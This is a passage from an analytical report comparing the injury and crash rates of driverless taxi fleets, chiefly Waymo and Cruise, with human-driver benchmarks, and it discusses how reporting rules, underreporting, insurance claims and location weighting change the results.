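| Leave out heavy vehicles and motorcycles | Police-reported crashes | +4% |
| Leave out freeways | Police-reported crashes | +19% |
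| Add unreported crashes | Injury crashes | +46% |
| Use Los Angeles County instead of the whole country | Injury crashes | +28% |
| Use San Francisco County instead of the whole country | Injury crashes | +230% |
| Count only sober, rested, attentive drivers (Goodall's estimate) | Crashes of every kind | −33% |

Raising the human rate makes a driverless fleet look better, and nearly every adjustment in the table raises it. Waymo employees made most of these adjustments, so a sceptic has reason to check them, but they are mostly sound. For example, counting vehicles instead of crashes corrects a plain mistake that Scanlon and colleagues found in five earlier publications, which had compared the number of human crashes with the number of driverless vehicles in crashes.

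### Crashes that police never record

Drivers often settle minor crashes between themselves. In a 2023 study for NHTSA, Blincoe and colleagues used police records, insurance data and a telephone survey to estimate that more than half of American crashes in 2019 went unreported to police, including 60% of those that only damaged property and 32% of those that injured someone. A driverless taxi's sensors detect almost every contact, and its operator must report any alleged injury. Comparing a fleet with raw police figures therefore makes human drivers look safer than they are.

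If the police hear about only 68 of every 100 injury crashes, dividing their count by 0.68 gives the total. Without this correction, the estimate of injury crashes human drivers would have had over Waymo's miles falls from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's estimated reduction falls from 82% to 74%. Scanlon and colleagues recommend considering results with and without the correction.

The share of unreported crashes probably varies a lot between places. San Francisco's health department compared hospital records with police reports and found no police report for 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants, 28% of pedestrians and 33% of cyclists. Blincoe and colleagues' national estimates were 27% for moderately injured people and only 6% for seriously injured ones. The two studies define severity differently, but the unreported share looks much larger in San Francisco. Waymo doesn't correct its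 serious-injury benchmark for underreporting, so that benchmark is probably too low, which makes the company's cars look worse by comparison.

The correction could also unfairly favor driverless fleets. As Teoh and colleagues point out, it assumes that the crashes people admit to not reporting are similar to the minor ones that driverless operators report. If the unreported human injuries were mostly too slight for a company to record, adding them would inflate the human injury rate.

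Estimates for minor crashes are much less reliable. Blanco and colleagues, who studied human drivers in cars fitted with cameras, estimated in 2016 that 84% of reportable property-damage crashes had no police report, while Blincoe and colleagues estimated 60%. The national rate for crashes of any severity is 8,940 vehicles per billion miles using the lower estimate and 19,800 using the higher one. Injury rates are a better benchmark in this respect because they need a smaller correction for unreported crashes.

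### The Standing General Order

Most data on driverless crashes come from NHTSA's 2021 reporting order, the Standing General Order (SGO). Companies must report a crash if the automated driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Until June 2025, they had to report any contact that caused, or allegedly caused, any damage or injury. Waymo's reports include a collision with a cardboard box and several cars that scraped their undersides on driveways. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

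Companies must also report crashes to which their car may have contributed without touching anything. In one case, a Waymo car had stopped near a junction to give way to a fire engine, which allegedly hit another stopped vehicle while driving around the Waymo. Police records usually omit vehicles that weren't hit, so Waymo's researchers leave such crashes out of their comparison. They also leave out crashes in which someone hit a Waymo car in a proper parking space. These exclusions make the two sets of data match, but the comparison can't detect harm a driverless car causes by getting in the way without being hit.

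Since NHTSA's third amendment to the order took effect on 16 June 2025, a crash without injuries needs a report only if it did more than $1,000 of damage, involved a single vehicle, or involved the driverless car striking another vehicle or an object. If a human driver bumps a stopped driverless taxi and does $500 of damage, the company no longer has to report it, but it still has to report the crash if the taxi bumps the human driver's car and does the same damage.

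No human crash records follow such a one-sided rule, so Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its total crash rate with a human benchmark. The total rate of reported crashes per mile may fall after June 2025 even if driving has not improved. The amendment should hardly affect injury comparisons, because companies must still report injury crashes regardless of the amount of damage.

The records also contain many duplicates. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents. General Motors and Cruise had each reported the same crashes, for example, and many companies had filed updates as new reports. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to mark the most complete report on each crash, adopt the injury scale that police use, and require companies to publish their mileage by month and place.

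### How one crash changed Waymo's result

Even when a company reports every crash, someone has to decide which ones injured a person. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues counted three injury crashes in Waymo's first 7.14 million driverless miles. That is 0.41 per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers, an 85% reduction. In their October 2024 revision, they counted four, which gave 0.6 per million miles and an 80% reduction.

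The fourth crash, in Phoenix, was already in the data. Waymo's report gave the severity of the injuries as unknown, but the written description mentioned that someone had gone to hospital. The original count left the crash out. Including it in the revised count raised Waymo's injury rate by a third because there were so few crashes.

It also weakened the paper's claim about Phoenix. In the earlier version, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's injury-crash rate there ran from 2% to 84% of the human rate, so the reduction was statistically significant. In the revised version it ran from 5% to 101%, so researchers could no longer rule out, at that confidence level, that Waymo's rate in Phoenix was the same as that of human drivers.

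In October 2024, Waymo began reading the descriptions of all crashes of unknown severity for its safety page. It later found that one of its downloadable files still used the old rule and had marked eight injury crashes as having no injuries, though the published rates were correct. The classification rule still matters because it applies to every crash, even though a single crash hardly matters now that the total is about 183.

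### Roads, places and hours

Human drivers crash less often per mile on freeways than on other roads, so leaving freeways out raises the human benchmark for police-reported crashes by 10% in Phoenix's county and 33% in San Francisco. The benchmark without freeways is the right comparison for a fleet that stays on city streets. If the company later adds freeways, it should either leave those miles out too or add freeway driving to the benchmark. Otherwise, the freeway miles would make the fleet look safer than it is.

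Crash rates also vary within a city, and busy central streets are more dangerous for all drivers. A fleet that drives mostly on those streets needs a benchmark from the same streets, so Waymo weights its human benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its current human rates are higher than Scanlon and colleagues' county figures by 15% in San Francisco, 10% in Los Angeles and 8% in Phoenix, and the weighting probably explains most of the increase.

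The human benchmark changes when a company changes where it drives. In the 7.14-million-mile study, the human rate for Waymo's whole service was 2,800 injury crashes per billion miles. It is now 3,770, mainly because of the weighting and because Waymo's mix of locations has changed. Phoenix, which has a low human rate, has gone from three-quarters of the miles to a third. An authority that set its threshold as a percentage below the human rate would have to decide whether to recalculate that rate each time a company expanded.

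Teoh and colleagues avoided weighting by using whole urban areas, which are simple to define and leave other researchers fewer choices to make. But their overall human rate weights each city by the miles people drive there. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles in their study but a tenth of Waymo's. Weighting the cities by Waymo's mileage instead would lower the human rate from 1,490 to about 1,350 and Waymo's advantage from 81% to 79%.

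Neither team could adjust for time of day, because official mileage figures don't separate day from night. Of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's taxis may drive more of their miles at night. If so, and if night driving is riskier, the benchmark is unfairly low for Waymo.

Weather, by contrast, favors Waymo in the comparison. In 2023 Waymo's operational design domain excluded thick fog, heavy rain and blowing sand, but the human figures include driving in all three. Speed limits may matter too. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, although the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of human crashes. Without mileage for those roads, nobody can tell how much of Waymo's advantage comes from driving on slower streets.

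The mileage for human drivers can also be wrong. In Phoenix, the official figure fell from 24.3 billion miles in 2023 to 19.8 billion in 2024, while the number of vehicles in injury crashes hardly changed, so the human injury rate rose by 22%. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the state reports mileage. They kept the figures after checking that doing so made little difference to the overall result.

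### The age of the car and the empty seats

Whether a crash injures someone depends partly on the car. Waymo's cars are much newer than the average American car, and newer cars protect their occupants better and often brake automatically. Some of Waymo's advantage over the average human driver may therefore come from the vehicle. Comparing Waymo with people who drive new cars would lower the human injury rate and give a better idea of how well the software drives. Di Lillo and colleagues made such a comparison in 2024 using insurance claims. The average car is still the right benchmark for estimating what happens when driverless taxis replace the cars now on the road.

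Empty taxis raise a similar question because they carry nobody who could be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars whose crashes Teoh and colleagues kept in their analysis, 31 were empty. Six of those 31 crashes involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 with passengers aboard.

If the crashes with empty cars had injured people as often as the others, 14 of them would have had an injury or unknown outcome instead of six, and the total would rise from 21 to 29. Increasing Waymo's injury rate by the same proportion would raise it from 280 to about 390 per billion miles and shrink its reduction from the human benchmark from 81% to 74%. This is a rough estimate because the crash counts are small, and empty cars may have milder crashes for other reasons, such as spending more time waiting by the kerb.

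Kusano and colleagues argue that empty miles belong in the comparison because they are part of the service. Including them is reasonable for estimating how many people the service hurts, as long as the estimate also allows for the extra traffic. To judge how well the cars drive, researchers can instead count crashes in which an airbag deployed, or use the force of each crash to estimate how likely it would have been to injure an occupant. Both methods work whether or not anyone was in the car.

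### Four ways to measure human crashes

Most comparisons start from police records because they are public and cover billions of miles. Scanlon and colleagues select the crashes and miles that resemble the fleet's driving, then estimate what the police missed. But California's police forces don't have to send the state their reports of crashes that only damaged property, and some send none. In San Francisco, about two-thirds of vehicles in recorded crashes were in injury crashes, compared with fewer than a third in Phoenix's county, probably because many minor crashes are missing from California's records. California's data are therefore better for counting injuries than for counting all crashes.

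Researchers can also filter the fleet's crashes instead of adjusting the human records. Teoh and colleagues read the description of every SGO crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. A crash in which someone complained of pain but left the scene usually didn't count, while any crash in which an airbag deployed did. At least two of the three researchers had to agree. They marked 80 of 736 crashes as reportable and 79 as possibly reportable, and counted both groups.

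Teoh and colleagues then compared their judgements with mentions of the police in the reports. Police were involved in 68% of the reportable crashes, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest. The researchers concluded that their method probably counted too many driverless crashes. But the last group was so large that its 16% is about 92 crashes, which brings the total with police involvement to roughly 180, more than the 159 that the researchers counted. Police involvement doesn't always lead to a police report, so the method may still be fair, but this check doesn't show that it errs towards counting too many. The researchers also concede that nobody can keep reading every description as fleets grow.

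Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police records, because people have a financial reason to file them. In 2023 Di Lillo and colleagues compared Waymo's liability claims over 3.8 million driverless miles with human drivers' claims in the same postal areas. They counted only claims that the insurer had paid or would probably pay, as a sign of who was responsible. Waymo had 76% fewer claims for property damage and none for injury. The method leaves out crashes that other people cause, so it is better for judging how a car drives than for counting everyone hurt in crashes involving it. Insurers' records are also harder for outsiders to obtain than police records.

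The most direct method is to put sensors and cameras in cars that people drive and look for crashes in the recordings. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* describes a study with General Motors, the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech that recorded 5.6 million miles by ride-hail drivers in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018, mostly on roads with speed limits up to 35 mph. Some cars were in both universities' studies, so the researchers could estimate how many crashes each university's recording system had missed. They estimated 64.9 crashes per million miles, or 64,900 per billion.

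Cruise used this rate to judge its driverless cars, and reported 65% fewer crashes over its first million driverless miles. But many of the human crashes were trivial. Kusano and colleagues note that the mildest category includes hitting a kerb or leaving the road without damaging the vehicle, which companies wouldn't have to report under the SGO. Cruise therefore also calculated a rate from only the 66 crashes that carried a meaningful risk of injury, which gave 11,760 per billion miles. That is still well above Waymo's 6,710 for San Francisco, partly because it includes crashes that risked injury but didn't cause any.

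Cruise also halved the overall rate to estimate how often human drivers were mainly responsible, assuming that one of the two drivers in a typical crash is to blame. The halved rate is a fair benchmark only for crashes in which the driverless car was judged mainly responsible. Comparing it with all of a fleet's crashes would make the fleet look twice as bad relative to human drivers.

The choice of benchmark can reverse the result for minor crashes. In a 2024 paper, the engineer Mary Cummings concluded that Waymo's cars crashed four times as often as human drivers. She had compared all of Waymo's reported contacts with police-reported human crashes. Kusano and colleagues replied by setting Waymo's record in San Francisco up to October 2023 against other benchmarks:

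| Human benchmark | Human crashes per billion miles | Waymo crashes per billion miles | Waymo's rate relative to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| US police-reported crashes | 4,100 | 16,500 | 4.0 times |
| San Francisco crashes, including an estimate of unreported ones | 10,500 | 16,500 | 1.6 times |
| Recorded ride-hail driving in San Francisco | 64,900 | 19,400 | 0.3 times |

The last Waymo figure is higher because it includes crashes that happened while the car was parked, which the ride-hail study may also include. Kusano and colleagues decided that minor crashes couldn't support a conclusion either way without a benchmark that had a clear minimum severity.

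### Drunk and reckless drivers

All the police-based figures include the drunk, distracted and reckless drivers whom Goodall left out of his benchmark. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to ask both whether driverless cars do better than people actually do and whether they do better than people could. Comparing driverless cars with the average rate answers only the first question, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating that rate doesn't by itself make a fleet safe.

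If Goodall's one-third reduction for attentive, sober drivers applies to injuries, the human rate of 1,490 falls to about 1,000, and Waymo's 280 is still 72% lower. But a fleet only 20% safer than the average driver would have about 20% more injury crashes than an attentive, sober driver. The difference is larger for deaths. By Koopman's estimate for unimpaired American drivers, a fleet with half the average death rate would still kill about a third more people per mile than they do.

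Building a benchmark of good drivers takes more than removing drunk drivers from the average. Police can identify many of the drunk drivers who crash, but mileage statistics don't show how far people drove while drunk. Researchers also can't simply delete every crash that involved a drunk driver, because drunk drivers hit sober people and driverless cars too. Deleting those crashes from the human record but keeping them in the driverless fleet's would make human drivers look too safe by comparison.

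An authority can use the average human injury rate to forecast total injuries and the rate for sober, attentive drivers to apply a rule like Britain's. A company's comparison with the average alone doesn't show whether its cars would meet such a rule.

### The RAVE checklist

In 2025 fifteen researchers from Waymo, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, universities and elsewhere published the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, which recommends how to compare automated vehicles with human drivers. It covers whether the comparison is valid, how open the method is, and how to interpret the results.

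Researchers should match the human data to the fleet's as closely as the records allow, and in particular reconcile the different rules for reporting crashes. When a judgement is uncertain, they should lean towards the choice less favourable to the fleet, as Teoh and colleagues did when they counted the possibly reportable crashes. They should also describe their data and methods well enough for others to check them. Waymo publishes the report number of each crash and the category it assigned, so outsiders can dispute individual decisions. Finally, researchers should state what their results cover. A finding about Waymo in Phoenix, for example, doesn't establish anything about another company or a city with snow.

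Waymo says the checklist is on its way to becoming an international standard, but for now nobody enforces it. Several people who helped write it also produced studies it applies to, and Waymo's researchers assessed their own compliance in an appendix to a 2025 paper. The checklist also leaves room for judgement. Teoh and Kidd helped write it, as did Scanlon and Kusano, yet the two teams calculated human rates of 1,490 and 3,770 injury crashes per billion miles. An authority that puts an injury threshold in a permit therefore has to specify how to calculate the human rate as well as how far below it the fleet must be.

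## What the crash records show

Nearly all the published evidence on driverless cars and injuries concerns Waymo. Waymo's own researchers, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the reinsurance company Swiss Re have each compared its record with human drivers' records. For most other companies, researchers have crash reports but not the mileage needed to calculate crash rates.

### Waymo's own figures

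Waymo's researchers have repeated their comparison as the fleet's mileage has grown. Each release covers the whole driverless record up to its end date.

| Record ends | Driverless miles | Crashes with serious injury or death | Crashes that deployed an airbag | All injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | not compared | not compared | 80% fewer |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
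| March 2026 | more than 220 million | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

The 2023 row is the corrected result from Kusano and colleagues. They also compared police-reported crashes of any severity and found 2.1 per million miles for Waymo against 4.68 for human drivers, or 55% fewer. Waymo's advantage has therefore been larger for crashes that hurt people than for crashes in general. The newest peer-reviewed paper in the series, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types.

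Waymo's reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers rose from 92% to 95% in six months, but late police reports may explain part of the rise. The percentages imply about three serious crashes in both the December and June releases, although human drivers would have had about 21 over the 100 million miles added between them. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report recording a serious injury or death, and it may not yet have had every report for early 2026. Seven more serious crashes would cut the reduction to 83%, which is still large.

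Waymo also publishes, for each crash type, the number of injury crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The last column below gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from Waymo's counts, treating the human figures as exact.

| Crashes, to June 2026 | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All injury crashes | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
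| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, one vehicle only | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
| Injury, front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

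The reductions are also large for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, though the confidence intervals are wide because the counts are small. Waymo has done worst in rear-end collisions, which make up nearly half of its injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers.

The size of the reduction also depends on the city.

| Area | Waymo miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
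|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's rate varies much less between cities than the human rate. San Francisco shows the largest reduction mainly because its human benchmark is so high. Waymo's San Francisco rate would be 66% lower than the Phoenix benchmark.

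*Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, but its crash rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. A growing fleet can have more crashes even if its driving improves, so crash counts alone are a poor measure of safety.

Results from small cities can mislead in the other direction. Waymo lists Atlanta, which it added to its figures in 2026, as having 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and the local press has covered the company's case there (Turnbull, 2026, *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*). But human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over Waymo's 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, and an equally dangerous fleet would have had none 15% of the time. Waymo also had none in Los Angeles, where human drivers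 would have had ten, so chance is a very unlikely explanation there.

### Have 841 people avoided injury?

When Waymo published the June figures in September, it claimed that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That number is its estimate of injury crashes prevented, assuming one injured person per crash, which is cautious because many crashes injure more than one.

Waymo also implicitly assumes that people would otherwise have driven all its miles, including the empty ones. If nearly half of its miles everywhere had no rider aboard, as Hubbard found in California, and all the riders would otherwise have driven their own cars, human drivers would have covered about 141 million miles and had about 530 injury crashes. The service would then have prevented about 350 injury crashes.

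The true number probably lies between 350 and 841 if the rides replaced car trips, because human taxis also run empty between fares. It would be lower if many riders would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home. Total injury crashes would increase only if Waymo drove more than about 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile it replaced.

### The Insurance Institute's count

Over Waymo's roughly 50 million driverless miles through 2024, Teoh and colleagues counted 64 crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The rate ratio (Waymo's rate divided by the human rate) is 0.32, meaning 68% fewer crashes per mile.

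| Crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo count | Waymo per million miles | Human drivers per million miles | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| No injury | 43 | 0.86 | 2.35 | 0.37 (0.27–0.49) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Unknown severity | 7 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.72 (0.34–1.50) |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
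| With a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| With a motorcyclist | 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |

Even if all seven of Waymo's crashes of unknown severity had injured someone, its injury rate would be 0.42 per million miles, still 72% below the human rate of 1.49.

The results for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are much weaker. Each interval includes 1, so the institute's data don't rule out that Waymo is no better than human drivers at avoiding them. The ratio for cyclists is above 1, but it is based on three crashes, and the comparison may be unfair to Waymo because human drivers' minor bumps with cyclists often go unreported. For now, most of the evidence that Waymo protects people outside cars comes from Waymo's own analysis, which covers five times as many miles as the institute's.

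The results also varied by city. In San Francisco, Waymo had 35% fewer crashes of all kinds and 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. These differences are smaller than in Waymo's analysis, partly because the institute's human figures cover the whole urban area. In Austin, where Waymo had driven only about half a million miles, its overall crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers.

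The 68% reduction is similar to earlier results. Teoh and Kidd found in 2017 that Google's self-driving cars, the predecessors of Waymo's, had 64% fewer crashes than human drivers, though those cars had people aboard who could take over.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) called the institute's work an independent study. The analysis was independent, but the evidence came largely from the companies. Waymo supplied its own mileage, and the operators wrote the crash descriptions the researchers read. Nearly all the descriptions had some text blacked out, a few were blacked out entirely, and phrases such as "minor damage" could mean many things. Teoh and colleagues also warn that their results may not hold for other companies or for places Waymo enters later.

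### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a check that depends less on crash descriptions. The larger of two studies by Swiss Re and Waymo (Di Lillo and colleagues) covered 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) lists nine claims by other people against Waymo for property damage and two for bodily injury. Human drivers would have had about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance, so Waymo had 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

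Two injury claims are very few, but chance alone can't explain the difference. A 95% interval for a count of two reaches about seven, which is still 71% fewer than 25.

Di Lillo and colleagues also compared Waymo with people who drove cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Waymo's claim rates were 86% lower for property damage and 90% lower for injury, reductions almost as large as before. The newer human-driven cars had perhaps a fifth fewer injury claims than the average car, so the age of Waymo's vehicles explains only a small part of its advantage.

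The claims method also has weaknesses. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) criticised the smaller Swiss Re study, which covered 3.8 million miles, for relying on estimates of how far insured people drove each year. The study also combined San Francisco and Phoenix, so readers can't see how the results differ between two very different cities.

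An insurer setting a price in one city can't rely on that city's record alone, so it normally combines the record with the average for all cities, giving the city's record more weight as it grows. Using 648 reported Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities, Jang calculated weights of 0.12 to 0.46 for each city's own record. More than half of every city's estimate therefore came from the all-city average. A regulator in a new city would have to rely entirely on evidence from elsewhere, and would need some reason to think its streets were similar.

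### Which car hits the other

Teoh and colleagues found 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another vehicle rear-ended a driverless Waymo and two in which a Waymo rear-ended another vehicle. Per mile, Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did. They were rear-ended 40% less often, but the interval for that result runs from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase. A car can avoid nearly all crashes in which it would rear-end the vehicle ahead, but it has much less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

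Waymo's airbag data fit this pattern. Its record to June 2026 includes 79 crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, but one deployed in the Waymo itself in only about 13 of them. In a rear-end crash, the front airbags of the striking car are much more likely to deploy than those of the car it hits.

Evidence on the other companies comes from *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which covers every operator that files federal crash reports but does not use mileage data. Jang collected 2,450 separate incidents from 2021 to August 2026. The comparison with human drivers uses only the 828 that happened by the end of 2024, because the national sample of police-reported crashes ends then. A language model assigned each crash to one of the federal crash types based on the company's description.

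Without mileage data, Jang could compare only the mix of crash types. Suppose that 20 of every 100 crashes with human drivers involve a single vehicle, but 8 of every 100 driverless crashes do. The driverless cars might have fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile, or they might have just as many and more crashes of other kinds.

Single-vehicle crashes were 0.19 to 0.56 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, depending on how serious a crash had to be for Jang to count it. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46. Waymo's mileage-based results suggest that the rates per mile are lower too, at least for that company, which had 97% fewer single-vehicle injury crashes and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers. Waymo's 56.7-million-mile paper also found its largest reduction at intersections.

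Jang analyzed rear-end crashes using a method called *quasi-induced exposure*. Each collision between two human drivers has one car that strikes and one that is struck, so human drivers as a group do both equally often. If the chance of being struck depends mainly on how much a car is on the road, the number of times a fleet is struck can stand in for its mileage. Driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them (a ratio of 0.12, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). Leaving out the largest operator gave a ratio of 0.14, but with a wider interval of 0 to 0.45.

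The method would make a car that brakes abruptly look safer than it is, because other drivers would hit it more often and the ratio would fall even if its own driving hadn't improved. Jang checked how often the cars had already stopped when they were hit from behind and found no sign of this. That check misses cars that were still braking hard, so the mileage-based comparison is better evidence. If Waymo's braking caused many rear-end crashes, its cars should get hit from behind more often per mile than human-driven ones, but they seem to get hit less often.

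In other types of crash, the driverless car had often stopped when a human driver would have been moving. It was stationary in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. Some of the driverless cars may have stopped to avoid a collision, and others may have stopped where nobody expected them to. The federal data don't distinguish between these cases.

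Jang also found that company descriptions can be unreliable for identifying which vehicle struck the other. The federal forms have separate fields for where the vehicles made contact, and these showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes. The language model, working only from the descriptions, identified seven of them, so Jang used the contact fields for the rear-end result. Human readers in the study by Teoh and colleagues worked from the same kind of description, so they may have missed some crashes in which a Waymo struck another vehicle.

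Jang found that 52% of driverless-car crashes involved an empty driverless car. Among crashes that met Jang's severity standard, someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty driverless car, 44% of those with an occupied one and 66% of those between human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. That supports the rough estimate that filling Waymo's empty cars would cut its injury reduction in the institute's data from 81% to 74%.

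### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise is the only other American company with a published rate for driverless crashes. Chen and Shladover, of UC Berkeley, compared several kinds of driving in San Francisco, excluding freeways. California's Department of Motor Vehicles paid for the work.

| Driving in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139.0 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
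| Automated cars with a safety driver, several companies | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | 0.99 million | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, free rides | 0.46 million | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 0.27 million | 17 | 63.9 |

Cruise claimed that over its first million driverless miles it had 65% fewer crashes than human ride-hail drivers, 94% fewer crashes in which its car was the main contributor, and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. By Chen and Shladover's figures, its crash rate was about four times that of Uber's drivers.

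Most of the disagreement comes from the human benchmark. Cruise's benchmark of 64.9 crashes per million miles combined recordings from two universities. Chen and Shladover noted that the recordings separately gave 36.2 and 50.5, and that the combined estimate may have counted some crashes twice. But their own benchmark of 15.5 is probably too low, because Uber drivers don't report every scrape to the company, while Cruise had to report any contact. The true human rate is probably between 15.5 and 64.9.

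Mileage may explain some of the rest. Chen and Shladover counted 727,000 driverless miles for Cruise up to August 2023, fewer than the million Cruise had claimed. Some of the missing miles may have been in other cities, but if any were in San Francisco, the calculated crash rate is too high.

The comparison between Cruise and Waymo is more reliable because the same federal rule covered both. Cruise had about 61 crashes per million miles, more than four times Waymo's rate. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but part of it may be because the two companies drove at different times and on different streets. In the institute's data, 35% of Cruise's reported crashes were serious enough that someone might have called the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's.

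Cruise's San Francisco record does not establish whether its cars injured people more often than human drivers did. The record included two injury crashes, or 2.8 per million miles, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 9.9. The human rate for the city is well inside that range on every benchmark.

Chen and Shladover's data also allow a rough comparison with ride-hail drivers, which Waymo doesn't make because it considers the public data on them inadequate. Uber's filing for 2020 included 518 San Francisco crashes in which someone alleged an injury, or 3.7 per million miles. Waymo's current rate in the city is 0.67, which is 82% lower. Uber's mileage covers only trips with passengers, and if its drivers drove an equal distance between fares, Waymo's rate would be about 64% lower. The pandemic also made 2020 an unusual year for traffic.

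### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese services

Tesla claimed 1 million unsupervised miles in September 2026. By the institute's figures, human drivers average 1.49 injury crash involvements over that distance. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 23% chance of having none, so a record with no injury crashes would be only weak evidence that Tesla's vehicles are safer.

Tesla hasn't made clear how many of the more than 10 million autonomous miles in the December figure were driverless. If all of them were, the figure would be far more useful, because human drivers would have had about 15 injury crashes over that distance.

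Tesla's much larger record with supervised driver assistance can't substitute for driverless data, because drivers prevent some crashes. Owners can also turn the system off on difficult streets, which a driverless taxi has to handle by itself. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that Tesla accounted for most federal crash reports on such systems. It attributed this to Tesla's fleet size and did not conclude that the cars were more dangerous per mile.

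In San Francisco, automated cars with safety drivers, including Cruise's, crashed about as often per mile as Uber drivers, while Cruise's cars without safety drivers crashed about four times as often. The rate for supervised cars combines several companies, so this comparison doesn't directly show how removing the driver affected Cruise's crash rate. In 26 of the 145 supervised crashes, the safety driver had taken over just before impact, and nobody knows how many other crashes such takeovers prevented.

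Zoox filed 53 crash reports between 2021 and 2024. Teoh and colleagues judged ten of these crashes serious enough that someone might have reported them to the police, and found that none of the ten involved a driverless Zoox. Zoox's driverless service has grown since, but without mileage figures, its newer reports can't be used to calculate a rate either.

The federal reporting order doesn't apply in China, so none of these American studies covers Baidu, Pony.ai or WeRide. Baidu publishes ride counts, which don't show mileage or injuries. If its 250,000 weekly rides at the 2025 peak averaged five miles, the fleet was covering 1.25 million miles a week with passengers. Four weeks at that pace would be enough driving to show an 80% reduction in injury crashes if human drivers had the American rate. Researchers would still need Baidu's mileage, its injury reports and a human benchmark for the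 same Chinese streets.

### What the records support for each company

| Company | Fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers? | Fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Yes, by about 80%, on city streets in its five measured areas | Not yet shown separately |
| Cruise | Unknown, with two injury crashes in 0.7 million San Francisco miles | Unknown |
| Tesla robotaxis | Unknown, because the driverless mileage is unclear | Unknown |
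| Zoox | Unknown, because it publishes too little mileage | Unknown |
| Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide | Unknown, because no comparable study covers them | Unknown |

The evidence that Waymo's vehicles have fewer injury crashes than human drivers is strong because different methods agree. Comparisons by Waymo and by the institute, both based on police reports, show a reduction of about four-fifths, and insurance claims show a larger one. But Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven few miles, and covers only five areas, although the company was serving 15 cities by the end of October.

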